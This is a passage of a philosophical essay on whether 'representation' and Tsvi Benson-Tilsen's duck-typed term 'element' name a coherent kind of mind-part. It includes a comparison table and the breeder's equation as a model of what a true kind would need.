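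In their later summary, Favela and Machery add the option of leaving the concept of representation imprecise. Molecular biologists and researchers who study behaviour mean somewhat different things by "gene", and a stricter definition might make it harder for them to talk to one another. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa go further, arguing that imprecision is unavoidable for now. Their example is the retina, whose cells respond to pressure as well as to light, which is why people see spots when they press on their eyes. Scientists say the cells represent light rather than pressure, because light is what matters for vision. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue that scientists can't yet make such choices in every case, because they don't know what a successful explanation of perception or memory will look like.

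This is a good reason not to impose a definition early, but it doesn't make every use of the word harmless. Krakauer complains in the discussion that "representation" is used for two unrelated things: the rich thoughts that people gradually lose in Alzheimer's disease, and neural activity that correlates with something in the outside world. Cao would let neuroscientists keep the word for neural activity, provided nobody presents a discovery about that activity as an explanation of rich thought. If Krakauer is right, "representation" is like "jade", a single name for two different minerals. We would then learn hardly anything about how a person thinks of an absent friend from a neuron's reliable response to faces.

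AI researchers may use the term in a third way. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the representations AI researchers discuss differ from those in cognitive science in their content, use and capacity to misrepresent.

### Benson-Tilsen's "element"

The term "representation" would not cover modules, and would cover heuristics and drives only in part, even if everyone agreed on what a representation is. In *Structure, creativity, and novelty*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2022), wanted a word that covers every part of a mind. He defines an element of a mind as "anything that combines to constitute the mind", at any level of description. He lists 89 categories as examples, including beliefs, concepts, modules, heuristics, drives, subagents, objective functions, emotions, grammar, proofs, stimuli, gradients and basins of attraction.

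By the Port-Royal rule, calling something an "element" should convey almost nothing about it. Benson-Tilsen uses the word only as an abbreviation for anything with pattern or structure, including things outside minds, and warns that it "is not really a type". For example, he says that elements take part in doing tasks. But doing a particular task is also an element, and it makes no sense to ask whether doing the task takes part in doing a task. He also says that minds create elements, but some elements are propositions, and on one common view a proposition such as *7 is prime* existed before anyone thought of it.

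He therefore calls statements about elements "duck-typed". The term comes from programming and alludes to the saying that whatever walks like a duck and quacks like a duck is a duck. In some languages, a program can call an object's "quack" procedure without first checking what sort of object it is. The program runs if the object has that procedure and stops with an error if it doesn't. Similarly, a statement about elements applies wherever it makes sense, and the reader finds out where by trying it on each case.

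The table tries five questions on six of the parts on his list.

| | Can it be true? | Can it be satisfied? | Can it run? | Can it be located? | Can it be copied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | yes | no | no | disputed | yes, by persuasion |
| Concept | only *of* something | in a different sense | no | disputed | yes, by learning |
| Module | no | no | yes | often | not between people |
| Heuristic | no | no | yes | only what carries it out | yes, by teaching |
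| Drive | no | yes | no | partly | no |
| Objective function | no | no, only scored | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |

Whether a belief has a location depends on whether beliefs are stored sentences, as Fodor holds, or dispositions of a whole person, as Stalnaker holds. The concept RED is true of a red bus, but it isn't true or false by itself. Logicians also say that the bus "satisfies" the concept, but they mean only that the bus is red, which is unrelated to the way water satisfies thirst. An objective function that is part of a training program can run, be stored on a particular computer and be copied. None of this applies to evolution's score, because no organism or machine has to calculate it. It is also doubtful that this score "combines to constitute the mind", since it belongs to the history of the species.

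No column has a plain "yes" for every part. The last column, on copying, comes closest, but copying means something different in each row. A friend who copies the woman's belief comes to accept the same proposition, and one who copies her heuristic follows the same steps. She can pass on the heuristic by explaining it, but not her thirst. We could ask a vaguer question that suits every row, such as whether the thing affects what a person does, but the answer would also be "yes" for things that aren't parts of a mind, such as a broken leg.

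### An abbreviation, a family or a kind?

A general term can still be a useful abbreviation. In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, tsvibt (2023) writes that nobody knows "what sort of mental element determines the effects of a mind". He is thinking of future AI systems, but the question applies to people as well. Asking which *goal* determines a mind's effects would assume that the answer is a goal, whereas "element" allows for a collection of habits or something that nobody has described yet. The essay also lists "element", "mechanism", "module" and "subagent" among the concepts that still need analysis. The risk is that people will make general claims about elements without checking whether the claims make sense for each one.

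Several narrower terms do better on both tests. Some of the rows in the table belong together. Modules and heuristics can run, so we can ask how long they take and what interrupts them. Beliefs, like pictures and maps, can be accurate or inaccurate, so we can ask what would correct them. Drives and goals direct behaviour, so we can ask what would satisfy them. These groups overlap, because a goal is also a representation, and cases such as shards are hard to place. The term "representation" is specific enough to exclude some things, so we can argue about whether a flytrap's hairs are representations, though the survey shows that the term has its own problems. ACT-R similarly has separate terms and equations for facts and rules, and an account of how they interact.

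It would be too hasty to conclude that no very general term could name a true kind. Biologists use "trait" for things as different as the depth of a bird's beak and the amount of milk a cow gives. The term is still informative, because traits that vary and are partly inherited respond to selection in the same way:

change in the next generation = heritability × selection.

If the heritability of milk yield is 0.5 and a farmer breeds from cows that give 4 litres a day more than average (and from bulls with equally good genes for milk), their daughters should give about 2 litres a day more than average. A biologist can use the same equation for beak size. So the term "trait" can cover things that differ in what they are made of and where they are found, as long as one law applies to them all.

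Nobody has found a comparable law for the parts of a mind. The drift-diffusion model fits both people and fruit flies, but it describes how they reach decisions and doesn't obviously apply to concepts or drives. Perhaps a theory of learning will show that beliefs, heuristics and habits all change according to the same rule. A word for whatever that rule changes would then name a kind in Khalidi's sense. That word would probably cover much less than Benson-Tilsen's list, since nothing a person learns can change the score by which evolution shaped her ancestors.
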